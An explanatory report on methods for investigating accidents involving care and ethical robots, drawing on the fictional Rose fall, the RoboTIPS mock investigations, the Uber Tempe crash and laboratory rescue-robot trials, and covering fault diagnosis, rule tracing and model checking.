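Rose slipped while standing on a chair to reach a high kitchen cupboard. She had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, and after the fall she was too weak for the robot to hear her from more than two metres away. The recorder's data for the previous 24 hours showed that the robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the home hub, including around the time of the fall, and that its cameras and navigation sensors were producing errors. The log had no entry for the fall, but it showed that the robot had asked aloud several times for help with its connection. The investigators conclude that Rose probably did not understand the problem.

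The why-because graph shows the fall and the missing alarm at the top as separate accidents, each with its own causes. The fall resulted from Rose's decision to reach for the cupboard. The causes of the missing alarm are more complicated, because the robot had four ways to detect that she needed help and all of them failed.

| How the robot could have learned of the fall | Why it did not |
|---|---|
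| Hearing Rose call | It was too far away, probably because it had lost track of where she was |
| Detecting the fall with its own sensors | Disinfectant had almost certainly damaged them |
| Receiving data from sensors around the home | The connection to the hub was down |
| Receiving a signal from her bracelet | She was not wearing it, and it also relied on the hub |

The hub was the worst weakness, because the robot could not have sent the alarm without the connection even if it had heard Rose or detected her fall. The investigators therefore first recommend a backup link over the mobile phone network. Next, they recommend that the robot report a lost connection to a maintenance engineer instead of to Rose. They also recommend better microphones, a daily reminder about the bracelet, an end to the disinfecting, and a hub that can make emergency calls by landline.

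None of these causes lies in the robot's ethical reasoning. The robot never registered the fall, so it had no emergency to weigh. Even if it had registered the fall and decided to call for help, the call would not have gone through. The closest to an ethical cause is the design choice to report connection faults to a confused resident. That choice was poor and affected her safety, but nothing in the case suggests that the robot weighed anyone's interests when it spoke to her.

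This case also shows a weakness in the counterfactual test. Undamaged sensors would not have produced an alarm, because the connection was down anyway, so on a strict reading the damage did not cause the missing alarm. Suppose the robot had also contained a rule against calling for help without the resident's consent. The test would rule that out as a cause too, since the alarm would still have failed without the rule. Investigators can avoid this problem by splitting the unevent into three and looking for the causes of each: the robot did not detect the fall, did not decide to call and could not send a call. A bad rule found this way belongs in the recommendations even if it did not affect the outcome.

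### The RoboTIPS mock investigations

Rose's investigators were fictional. To see how real people would cope, RoboTIPS, a British research project that began in 2019, staged three investigations. In each, investigators questioned volunteers playing witnesses and read data from an ethical black box.

The opening exercise used a version of the Rose case with a Pepper, a humanoid robot. Five colleagues from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory played the parts in the pilot in April 2022. All were men, so Rose became Ross. According to Winfield's blog post on the pilot, only the man playing Ross knew the whole scenario, and the two investigators knew nothing about it beforehand. They worked out the robot's role from the scene, the log and sometimes unreliable witness statements. Winfield withheld the detailed findings so as not to spoil the repeat, which the team ran in July with new investigators,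 one an expert in accident investigation and the other in robot safety. RoboTIPS (2025), the project's news page, reports that they too deduced the robot's role correctly.

The toy dog exercise, held in Oxford in June 2023, involved psychological harm, which investigators could not photograph. In the story, a young girl becomes so attached to her robot dog that it causes her stress, and a software virus makes things worse by changing the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the team did not stage the harm, only the investigation. RoboTIPS reports that the investigators found the cause of the dog's misbehaviour from the testimony and the log. A frozen copy of the software would have been more useful here than in any other exercise, because comparing it with the manufacturer's version could reveal a virus directly.

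The exoskeleton exercise of February 2024 has the fullest published account. As in Rose's case, the investigators had two accidents to explain. Before the box fell on Paul, the wearer, he had scuffled with a co-worker, Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Mike said that Paul had used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, and Paul denied it. The recorder should have stored 12 values a second: six from the muscle sensors and the commands based on them, and six for the position, torque and temperature of the elbow joints. The joint data showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike. But an unplanned fault kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log. The investigators could not tell whether Mike had been pushed or had tripped, and Winfield and colleagues rate the finding as low confidence.

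The finding about the box was given high confidence. Every value in the log fell to zero at the time of the accident, which Winfield and colleagues call unambiguous evidence of a power loss. "Unambiguous" is a little too strong, because they also report that a row of zeros could mean a broken recorder, and they suggest logging a regular "heartbeat" to confirm that the robot is on and working. The testimony supports a power loss, since Paul said that the device had stopped responding to him, and the paramedic could not move his arm because the exoskeleton had stiffened. The conclusion was correct, as the organisers had cut the power.

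By the project's own account, all three exercises succeeded. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the method would work on an unexplained accident. Each investigation had only two investigators, and Carl Macrae, an authority on accident investigation in aviation and healthcare, led all three, according to *New paper* (Winfield, 2024). Macrae had also co-written the Rose case, so he may have had a good idea of where to look in the Pepper exercise. The organisers had planted the main causes, so there was certain to be something to find. The exoskeleton team had a day for work that would normally take weeks or months.

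No team investigated the same accident without the recorder's log, so it is impossible to say how much the log improved the findings, although Winfield and colleagues call its role critical. Giving the log to only some teams would be a fairly easy way to find out.

A more basic gap for ethics programming is that none of the accounts describes a robot with an ethical layer. Pepper followed a predefined behaviour, and the exoskeleton amplified its wearer's movements. The investigators showed that they could find a power cut, but it is still unknown whether they could find a badly ordered rule, and later work by the project does not seem to answer this. The project's list of papers, *publications and useful links*, goes up to a 2025 conference paper on investigating psychological accidents with data recorders. None of the listed titles mentions a test with an ethical layer, or the Pepper exercise,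 on which the team had promised a full report.

### What a system-level method adds

The last recommendation in Rose's case is to advise the cleaner not to use disinfectant on the robot. But the cleaner was following the complex's infection-control instructions, and her replacement would presumably receive the same ones.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, is designed to catch this sort of problem. Investigators first draw a diagram of the people, organisations and machines that were supposed to keep the system safe, showing the instructions passed down and the information sent back. They then ask what each was responsible for, what information it had, and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time. For Rose, the diagram would include the manufacturer, the complex, the cleaner, the hub and the robot. It would probably show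 that the complex had no way of learning that its hygiene rules were ruining the sensors, and that nobody was responsible for comparing those rules with the manufacturer's care instructions. The robot could therefore have lost its hearing and much of its sight even if each party had done its own job properly.

A why-because graph can include these causes as unevents, and Winfield and colleagues do want investigators to look at management and regulators. But an investigator has to think of each missing conversation before adding it to the graph, whereas the CAST drawing leaves a visible gap where the conversation should have been. CAST, though, has no equivalent of the counterfactual test, so it can produce a long list of organisational flaws without showing which of them made a difference. The two methods work well together because the graph shows what led to the harm and CAST explains why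 the organisation let those causes persist.

If the care robot's danger threshold was too small, for example, a causal graph might trace the accident back only as far as that threshold. Investigators using CAST would also ask the people who chose it what they knew about residents' homes and whether they ever received reports of near misses.

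## Separating ethics faults from other causes

A causal graph may lead investigators to the moment when the care robot could have stepped in front of the resident but carried on with the tea. They then have to find out which part of the robot went wrong.

### From sensing to movement

The robot's movement comes at the end of a chain of six steps, each with its own possible faults:

1. Sensing. The camera and other sensors measure the hallway. A dirty lens or a dead microphone is a sensor fault.
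2. Belief. The software turns the measurements into a description, such as "resident, 2 m from the cellar door". It may mistake her for a coat stand or put her in the wrong place.
3. Prediction. The software estimates where she will go and what each action would lead to. It may wrongly predict that she will turn towards her armchair.
4. Option set. The software assembles the actions it will compare. It may leave out the rescue.
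5. Ethical choice. The ethics programming picks an action. It may depart from the designers' written rules (an implementation fault), or the rules themselves may be wrong or incomplete (a specification fault).
6. Movement. The motors carry out the action. A wheel may stick, or another component may stop the robot.

Errors in the first three steps reach the ethics programming as input faults. They can be hard to spot because predictions contain assumptions about people. Bremner and colleagues' simulation assumed that a person would stop once within 0.5 m of the robot. This held in their trials because they had programmed the robot playing the person to stop. A real resident might walk round the robot or push past it and then fall, and the log would still show a sensible choice with a good predicted outcome.

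Some inputs, such as whether a person understands a risk, are not physical measurements. Dennis and Fisher point out that a simulation can predict collisions but is of little use for judging risks to someone's free will. They suggest that a home-support robot might check that a smoker knows the dangers, then let her smoke. If the robot wrongly recorded that she knew them, investigators could not detect this input fault from camera images.

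Published experiments probably make input faults look rarer than they are. Dennis and Fisher found that the case studies for the systems they surveyed either gathered evidence in very simple ways or supplied the correct information directly. For example, the team behind the military ethical governor assumed the governor could identify targets accurately.

If the rescue is missing from the option set, the cause may be in code that nobody thought of as part of the robot's ethics. Dennis and Fisher describe a laboratory robot whose ordinary control system proposed a short list of actions to its ethical layer. They conclude that the control system must have implicitly used ethical considerations to draw up the list.

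Timing can go wrong at any step. If a robot correctly decides to block the resident's way but does so half a second too late, it has still failed, even though every value in its log may be right.

### Altered settings and tampering

Somebody may also have changed the robot after it left the factory. Charisi and colleagues warn that people can build AI systems that behave unethically, or induce existing ones to do so, deliberately or by accident. In a laboratory experiment, Vanderelst and Winfield showed that changes to an ethical robot's software could make it behave harmfully.

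An attacker could stop a robot from protecting people without changing its ethical rules. Bremner and colleagues' robot relied on a map that marked one object as dangerous. If someone had changed that mark to "safe", the robot would have had no reason to intervene. Covering a camera or lowering a distance threshold could have a similar effect.

Many harmful changes are not attacks. The resident may have chosen a setting that keeps the robot out of her way, or a technician may have loaded the wrong file. Sometimes harm can occur without any change to the robot. Bremner and colleagues' robot was designed to put obeying orders above protecting itself, so anyone allowed to give it orders could have sent it into danger.

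To find out whether a change to the robot's software contributed to the accident, investigators can run the robot's version and the manufacturer's released version on the same recorded inputs. If only the altered version leaves the resident unprotected, the change was a necessary cause. If both versions do, the accident would have happened anyway, though somebody may well have tampered with the robot. If the resident made the change through an ordinary menu, investigators should ask why the menu allowed it, because allowing it may be a specification fault.

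### Six tests

Investigators can look for the faulty step with six tests. Each is fairly ordinary engineering, but nobody tried them on a robot with an ethical layer in the published mock investigations. The robot's inputs come first because nobody can judge its choice fairly without knowing what information it had.

Investigators compare the position, speed, identity and predicted path that the robot logged for each person with the reconstructed timeline. If they find a difference, they check the raw sensor data. If an image shows the person clearly, they can rule out the camera and suspect the software that interpreted the image.

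**2. Replaying the logged inputs.** Investigators can replay the logged inputs through the frozen copy of the robot's software to see whether it makes the same choice. If the copy chooses the same action, the log probably contains everything that mattered. If it doesn't, the log may lack an input, the software may include a random element, or the copy may differ from what was running at the time. Investigators should use the same type of computer as the robot's, since a faster one could hide a delay.

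**3. Replay with corrected inputs.** Investigators replace false values with true ones, first individually and then together, to see which error changed the robot's choice. They need to correct each value from the moment it first went wrong. The test is limited because once the replayed robot acts differently, the resident might have reacted differently too, so investigators are relying on a simulation of her behaviour from that point on.

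**4. Compare the choice with the written rules.** Someone who did not write the software works out which action the rules required, given the inputs the robot had. Tracing how the software itself applied the rules is a separate job. This step also means establishing which document states the rules. Bremner and colleagues explain in prose that their robot prefers the task that keeps the person further from danger, but the formal definitions in the same paper appear to reverse the comparison. Read literally, the definitions favour a task that leaves the person 0.5 m from danger over one that leaves the person 2 m away. The robot behaved correctly in the trials, so the error is presumably in the paper, not the code, but an investigator who had only the definitions could report an implementation fault that did not exist.

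**5. Investigators check whether a better action was in the option set.** If it was, they look at how the software ranked the options. If not, they look at the software that proposes actions and whatever is supposed to trigger it.

**6. Check whether the robot carried out the chosen action.** The log of demanded and actual motor positions usually settles this.

| Test | Result | What it implies |
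|---|---|---|
| 1. Beliefs and scene | They differ | Input fault, which may not have affected the choice |
| | They agree | The cause lies later in the chain |
| 2. Logged inputs | Same choice | The log probably holds what determined the choice |
| | Different choice | Missing data, randomness, timing or altered software |
| 3. Corrected inputs | Safer choice | The robot would have chosen better without the input fault |
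| | Same choice | The robot would have failed even with a true picture |
| 4. Written rules | Choice departs from them | Implementation fault or altered software |
| | Choice follows them | Specification fault, if the choice was wrong |
| 5. Option set | Better action present | The ranking needs explaining |
| | Better action absent | The software that proposes actions needs explaining |
| 6. Movement | Robot did as commanded | The motors are not to blame |
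| | Robot did something else | Mechanical fault, or another component overrode the choice |

Investigators should run all six tests even if the first one finds a fault, because a robot can have both an input fault and a bad rule. Repairing the sensor would leave the bad rule in place. The tests cannot show whether a choice was morally wrong.

### A threshold with no margin

Suppose the care robot had a written rule to step in when it predicted that a person would come within 0.5 m of a hazard. It predicted that the resident would pass 0.9 m from the cellar stairs, so it carried on with the tea. She actually passed 0.3 m from the stairs, and she fell.

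The robot predicted 0.9 m when the correct figure was 0.3 m. When investigators replay the logged inputs, the robot carries on with the tea again. When they replace the prediction with the correct figure, it steps in. It followed its written rule both times, it can evidently generate a rescue, and its wheels worked. The immediate fault is therefore in the input, and the manufacturer could say that the ethics programming worked correctly.

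That would excuse the designers too easily if they knew how unreliable the predictions were. Suppose their trials had shown errors that followed a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m. If the robot had no other information, a prediction of 0.9 m would mean about a 16% chance that she would come within 0.5 m of the stairs, and the robot treated that as no danger at all.

The threshold also implies a judgment about how bad a missed rescue is compared with a needless interruption. Let *p* be the chance that the resident is in danger, *M* the harm of a missed rescue and *N* the harm of a needless interruption. If stepping in always works, it is the better choice when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*N*. With a threshold of exactly 0.5 m, which leaves no margin, the robot steps in only when danger is more likely than not. That makes sense only if *M* and *N* are equal, so that a fall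 down the cellar stairs is no worse than getting in someone's way. Raising the threshold to 1.1 m would have prevented this fall. It would make the robot step in when the chance of danger reached about 7%, which is consistent with a missed rescue being about 14 times as bad as a needless interruption.

A larger margin makes the robot block people more often when they are in no danger. Someone who would safely pass 1.3 m from the stairs would find the robot in her way about 2% of the time with the 0.5 m threshold and about 31% of the time with the 1.1 m threshold. She might reasonably object to a robot that keeps blocking her own hallway. Setting the margin, even at zero, is a value choice because it requires weighing her safety against her freedom to move around.

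An accident caused by input errors may also involve a fault in the ethics programming, depending on what the design documents show. If the designers knew about the errors and left out a margin for them, the specification is at fault as well as the input. The same is true if they left out the margin because they never measured the errors. If the specification called for a margin and a programmer omitted it, the fault is in the implementation. Bremner and colleagues included such a margin in their threshold, so there is a precedent for it.

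How a fault is classified can also depend on how engineers divided up the software. Charisi and colleagues observe that there are many ways to turn continuous sensor values into the yes-or-no statements that rules use. The missing margin would look like an input fault if the threshold were in the prediction module and the ethical layer received only "in danger: no", but would be a specification fault if the same line of code were in the ethical layer.

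### The Tempe crash

The tests can be applied to the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A modified Volvo SUV that Uber was testing hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The investigators describe no ethical layer in the SUV, so any value choices were in the ordinary driving software.

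The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline that the investigators compiled from Uber's data. In shortened form, it runs as follows:

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go | What happened in the SUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Continued at 44 mph |
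| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the left lane | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the SUV's lane | Software planned to steer round her |
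| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the SUV's lane | Software recognised an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Along the SUV's lane | Alarm sounded and software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turned the wheel |

The SUV hit her at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

**Beliefs.** The sensors worked, since the radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and the system reported no sensor failures. However, the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore repeatedly classified her as standing still or travelling along the next lane, although she was walking steadily across the road. Keeping her previous positions might have compensated for the misclassification. Identifying her correctly might not have been enough, because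 the software did not assume that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

This was an input fault, and it explains the loss of more than four seconds but not the last 1.2 seconds. By then the software still misclassified her but had detected that she was in the SUV's path.

At the investigators' request, Uber supplied a playback of the sensor and vehicle data. A playback shows what happened without rerunning the decision software. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* also describes a replay, in which Uber fed the recorded sensor data to its software from September 2018, six months after the crash. The newer version recognised the pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

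That is good evidence that Uber's changes would have prevented this crash, although the company was testing its own product. It doesn't show which change was responsible, because the new version remembered an object's earlier positions, expected some pedestrians to cross away from crosswalks, no longer held back braking, and included other changes. Test 3 requires running the old software with corrected inputs, and the NTSB does not describe anyone doing that.

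The software seems to have done what its designers intended, so the evidence points to the design rather than an implementation fault. The designers defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or for a deceleration that changed faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber said it feared that false alarms could otherwise make the vehicle swerve or brake violently for no reason. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision after the second had passed, the software would not use it to soften the impact. Instead, it sounded an alarm and slowed the vehicle gradually.

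**Option set.** The SUV was physically capable of better actions than those available to Uber's software. Police tests found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, but the software could use no more than 0.71 g. Volvo had also fitted automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. The two companies believed that the radars would probably interfere with each other, and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

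**Movement.** The NTSB found no mechanical defect that could have affected the SUV's performance. A slight communication delay makes it unclear whether the gradual slowdown began before the operator took the wheel, but the order made little difference because only a fifth of a second remained before impact.

### How two faults can hide each other

The effects of the one-second delay and the limits on braking are hard to separate. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, not made by the NTSB, suggests that the SUV was about 22 m from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. Braking at 0.92 g from that instant would have stopped it in about 21 m. But if the brakes had taken a fifth of a second to respond, the SUV would have hit the pedestrian at about 14 mph.

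If Uber had removed only the delay, the software would have calculated immediately that the permitted braking could not prevent a collision. It would then have sounded the alarm a second earlier and slowed the car gently. The operator might have looked up slightly sooner, but she would have had very little time to react.

If Uber had instead kept the delay but allowed full braking after it, only about 3.5 m would have been left to brake, and the SUV would have hit the pedestrian at about 36 mph instead of 39.

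Neither change would have achieved much alone, but together they might have saved her life. As in Rose's case, an investigator who applied the counterfactual test to one fault at a time could dismiss both. Testing combinations as well is safer, especially when the same engineers designed two features to work together.

### What the NTSB named as causes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her personal phone distracted her. The phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

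| Factor | Place in the statement of probable cause | Treatment elsewhere in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Operator inattention | The probable cause | A finding links it to over-trust in automation |
| Company safety culture | Named as the source of three contributing factors | Several findings |
| Misclassification and wrong prediction | Absent | A finding criticises Uber for not managing this risk |
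| Limits on emergency braking | Absent | A finding concludes that refusing to brake when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk |
| One-second delay | Absent | The analysis calls it possibly reasonable technically, but criticises it in combination with the braking limits |

The NTSB attributed three contributing factors to Uber's safety culture: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It also named as contributing factors the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

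The operator's inattention was tied to the company's culture. Uber had installed cameras that could have shown operators using their phones, but it rarely reviewed the videos. About five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB cites research finding that people monitor automation less well when it rarely fails, yet Uber's design relied on one person to catch rare failures. In a separate statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg applied the term "automation complacency" to Uber's decision to drop the second operator as well.

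The NTSB did not describe any of this as ethics programming, so an ethical reading of its facts is an interpretation. On that reading, the delay and the braking limits were value choices, because they gave protecting people from needless hard braking priority over protecting anyone who really was in the road. The worry about needless braking was reasonable. In 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test vehicle, though the NTSB does not say that hard braking was the reason. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45, so the trade-off may still have existed at the old speed.

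Programming the software not to brake hard when braking could only soften an impact is harder to defend. The software had already spent a second checking whether the hazard was real, so a false alarm was presumably less likely than at the start. That weakened the case for gentle braking, and by then the danger to the pedestrian was almost certain.

The failure to expect people to cross away from crosswalks was less clearly a value choice. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its operators to watch for them, but the NTSB's account doesn't suggest that anyone decided they deserved less protection. The failure looks more like an omission, though its effect was much the same, because these people were less likely to be recognised in time.

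### Why one label is not enough

Any one of three changes would probably have prevented the death in Tempe or made it much less likely: the operator watching the road, the software remembering the pedestrian's earlier positions, or Uber leaving Volvo's emergency braking on. Each omission was necessary for the crash to happen as it did. The counterfactual test identifies such causes but does not rank them or give each a percentage of the blame.

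Anyone who names a single cause tends to pick a single remedy. If the cause was "a distracted operator", Uber needed a better operator. Prosecutors later charged the operator. If the cause was "misclassification", Uber needed better recognition software, but the same braking rules would have applied the next time the software recognised an object too late. If the cause was "bad ethics programming", Uber could have rewritten the braking rules and still relied on one bored operator to supervise the vehicle.

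Investigators can avoid this by reporting a separate finding, with its own level of confidence, for each step in the chain and for the people and organisations around it. In the half-metre example, they could report with high confidence that the robot misjudged the resident's path by 0.6 m and that a correct prediction would have made it step in. They could also report, with confidence depending on the design documents, that the designers knew about errors of this size and left no margin for them. The manufacturer would then have to fix the prediction and reconsider the threshold.

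## Tracing a decision made by written rules

Investigators can compare a robot's choice with its written rules to see whether the choice complied with them. To learn how the software reached that choice, they have to trace its reasoning, which is easiest when the ethical layer is a belief-desire-intention program. The name comes from a theory of how people plan. Beliefs are the program's stored statements about the world, which may be false. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is pursuing now.

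Bremner and colleagues wrote the decision module of their ethical layer in this style. An earlier design had reduced each action to a single score, which was efficient but made the robot's decisions hard to understand and verify.

### From beliefs to a choice

The module stores its beliefs as named entries with values. If the entry "danger_close" has the value 1, the program treats the person as close to danger. Another entry, "task", lists the candidate tasks. Each rule has a guard, which is a condition on the beliefs, and a body, which the program runs if the guard is true. The program repeats a short cycle:

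1. It updates its beliefs, typically from sensor data.
2. It removes any goals it has achieved. (This module had no goals, so here the step did nothing.)
3. It finds the first rule in its list whose guard is true and runs that rule's body.

The guard of a task-choosing rule is true only if one task beats every other task in a head-to-head comparison. The rule's body then adds the belief that the winner is the current task. The software that controls the motors reads this belief and carries out the task.

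Each comparison goes through up to four measures in order:

1. How far from danger would the person end up?
2. If a person has given an order, how close would the robot get to the place it was sent?
3. How far from danger would the robot end up?
4. If the person is close to danger, which task needs the shorter walk? If not, which gives the robot the longer wait before the person arrives?

The last measure is there because a NAO can fall over when it walks, and arriving early leaves room for errors in the predicted path.

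The program moves on to the next measure only if the two tasks tie on the current one, which happens when both meet a threshold. With the threshold of 1.5 m, a task that keeps the person 3 m from danger is no better than one that keeps her 1.6 m away. If only one task meets the threshold, it wins. If neither does, the better one wins, however small the difference. The team used thresholds so that small changes in sensor readings would have less effect on the robot's behaviour.

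### What the recorder showed in the NAO trials

The team ran five trials, in which one NAO stood in for the person. Object A was dangerous and object B was safe.

| Trial | Situation | What the log showed | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The person stood still and the robot's goal was A | Going to A would endanger the robot | Walked to B |
| Obedience | The same, but the person had ordered the robot to A | Only A satisfied the order | Walked to A |
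| Rescue | The person walked towards A and the robot's goal was B | Two interception points kept the person safe, and both endangered the robot | Chose the point that was less dangerous for itself, then went to B |
| Rescue against an order | The person walked towards A, having ordered the robot to A | The same two points were too far from A, but the person's safety ranked higher | Intercepted the person, then went to A |
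| Rescue with the fourth measure switched on | As in the rescue trial, with smaller danger distances | Two points were safe for both | Chose the point with the longer wait |

The self-preservation and obedience trials are the most useful pair for an investigator, because they differ only in whether the robot had a belief that someone had given it an order. That belief reversed the robot's behaviour. The log shows that the order was enough to decide between the two tasks, so the program never compared them on the robot's own safety. Someone who saw a robot walk into danger might suspect a broken sensor, but an investigator could use the log to trace the decision to the order.

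The log also shows that a rescue involves many decisions. During the rescue trial, the target point shifted as the robot replanned and corrected its estimates of walking times. An investigator who reads only the entry closest to the accident could miss a mistake the robot made several seconds earlier.

### A rule that never fires

None of these trials contained a wrong decision. An invented defect shows what one could look like in a trace.

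Suppose a designer notices that the care robot walks an extra metre to keep the resident only a few centimetres farther from danger. She adds a tolerance of 0.2 m. If two tasks would leave the resident at distances from danger that differ by no more than that, the program treats them as equally safe and prefers the one with the shorter walk. The change seems sensible and passes a few tests.

The resident then heads for the cellar stairs. The robot could intercept her at any of three places, which are equal on every other measure.

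| Task | Resident's distance from the stairs | Robot's walk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 m | 3 m |
| B | 0.85 m | 2 m |
| C | 0.7 m | 1 m |

The comparisons come out as follows:

- **A against B:** The distances differ by 0.15 m, so they count as equal, and B wins with the shorter walk.
- **B against C:** The distances again differ by 0.15 m, and C wins with the shorter walk.
- **A against C:** The distances differ by 0.3 m, which is more than the tolerance, so A wins because it is safer.

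Task B beats task A, C beats B, and A beats C, so no task beats all the others. In the program that Bremner and colleagues built, a rule does not fire if it finds no best option. The robot therefore adds no new current task and does not step in.

Depending on the rest of its software, it might stop instead, or it might keep following the last task it stored, which was to carry the tea. That would leave the resident on the stairs, 0 m from danger, so it ranks last under the robot's own rules, far below A, B and C.

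An investigator can find the defect from the log with some work. The log would show that the program believed danger was close, that it had all four tasks and their scores, and that no task-choosing rule ran. If the beliefs kept updating, the program had not crashed. But Bremner and colleagues describe storing the comparison results only when a comparison rule runs. Read literally, this means the recorder would omit the circular results in the case where they matter most. Investigators can recompute them from the logged scores and the frozen code. Four tasks need only six comparisons, and three of the results form the circle.

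The software followed the designer's written rule, so this is a specification fault. It would be easy to overlook in a review, because each comparison is reasonable on its own. It could also come and go, because the distances change as the resident walks. The circle might vanish a second later and the robot might set off, too late to reach her.

The original rules cannot produce such a circle. Bremner and colleagues give an informal proof of this in their supplementary material. The proof requires that if two tasks are level on a measure, any task that beats one of them on that measure also beats the other. The tolerance breaks this condition. In the example, B and C are level on distance, but A beats C and is only level with B.

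Fixed distance bands remove the circle. The designer could divide the distance from danger into bands 0.2 m wide, starting from zero, and let the length of the walk matter only between tasks in the same band. C falls in the 0.6 to 0.8 m band, B in the 0.8 to 1.0 m band, and A in the band starting at 1.0 m, so A ranks first. Because each task has one band number and one walking distance, sorting by band and then by walk puts all the tasks in a single order.

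Bands also have drawbacks. Distances of 0.79 m and 0.81 m fall in different bands, so the robot might still take a longer walk for a difference of 2 cm. Two tasks could also share a band and need equally long walks, which would again leave no best task. Bremner and colleagues assumed that no two tasks tie on any measure and left removing that assumption to further work. A designer could settle such ties by having the robot choose the task listed first.

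Task A also sits exactly on the edge of a band, so a rounding error can put it in the wrong one. The team's ethical layer is written in Python, where dividing 1.0 by 0.2 and rounding down with the built-in operator gives 4, not 5, because the computer stores 0.2 as a slightly larger number. Using that operator would put A in the same band as B, and the robot would choose B. It would still step in, but it would leave the resident 15 cm closer to the stairs than the designer intended.

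### Two people in danger

A robot can also make a series of reasonable decisions that add up to a failure. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes laboratory trials of an earlier rescuer, a small wheeled robot called an e-puck. Other e-pucks stood in for people and drove straight towards a virtual hole, 60 cm square, that they could not detect. Every half second, the rescuer simulated about 30 possible moves ten seconds ahead and scored the results. When one "person" was in danger, the rescuer intercepted it in every run.

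The team then sent two of these robots towards the hole at once, from equal distances. Winfield (2014), in a blog post with the same title, gives the results of the 33 runs:

| Robots rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

The rescuer had time to save at least one of the robots. When the team studied the videos, they found that it sometimes started towards one robot, turned towards the other and lost too much time to reach either. Winfield told Create Digital, an Australian engineering magazine, that the team took a while to work out why. The rescuer had no short-term memory and recalculated everything from scratch every half second, so it could reverse its choice each time.

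A log that recorded the rescuer's target every half second would have shown the target alternating between the two robots. Each entry on its own would have looked fine, since saving either robot was a good choice. Investigators need to check how often a robot's choice changes as well as whether each choice follows the rules.

There is a good case for calling the hesitation a control fault, because the rescuer lacked a way to stick to a choice. The standard engineering remedy is hysteresis, which means the robot keeps its current target unless another becomes better by a set margin. Thermostats use the same idea to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds. This remedy doesn't require anyone to say whose life matters more.

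But the team had also deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two robots, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds and not engineering ones. A rule that always put one robot first might have prevented the hesitation too. A rule for breaking exact ties would probably have helped less, because the scores would rarely be exactly equal, given small differences in position and timing.

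Setting the margin in the control remedy is a value judgment. The robot still hesitates if the margin is too small, but if it is too large, the robot may keep heading for someone who has already stopped safely while another person walks into the hole.

The hesitation looks like it began as a control problem, but it still counts as a specification fault. The software followed its designers' instructions, which did not tell the robot to finish a rescue. Investigators could test this by simulating the failed runs again with a short-term memory for the target. If the robot then saved one person each time, it would not have needed a ranking of the two people. The 2014 paper does not report such a test.

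A robot with such a memory should still recalculate often because, according to the paper, constant recalculation corrected errors in the simulation as the rescuer got closer. Hesitation does not always prevent a rescue. In *Could we make a moral machine*, Winfield shows a clip from later experiments in which an "indecisive robot" saves both.

All of this evidence comes from laboratories. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) thought ethical robots were unlikely to be in real-world use for some years.

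### What model checking adds after an accident

Investigators can replay a log to test the decision the robot made, and use model checking to test decisions it has not yet had to make. A model checker is a program that explores every state a model of the software can reach, for every combination of inputs, and checks whether a stated property holds in all of them. If the property fails, the checker produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

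After the care robot's accident, investigators could check the property "if a rescue beats carrying the tea, the robot selects a rescue". The counterexamples would show where the robot would make the same wrong choice again. Checking tools often stop at the first counterexample, so investigators may have to exclude it and rerun the check until no more appear. The investigation of one fall could then produce a complete list of the situations in which the model predicts another.

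Bremner and colleagues used model checking on their decision module before any accident. They wrote one property for each of Asimov's laws. For the first law, they checked that the robot never selects a task if the alternative would be better for the person's safety. With two candidate tasks, the model had 1,192 states, and each property took less than a minute to check. With three tasks, the team gave up after a week because the model had grown too large. They then added assumptions that ruled out some combinations of inputs, which left 1,708,076 states. Each property took 64 to 77 hours to check, and all three held.

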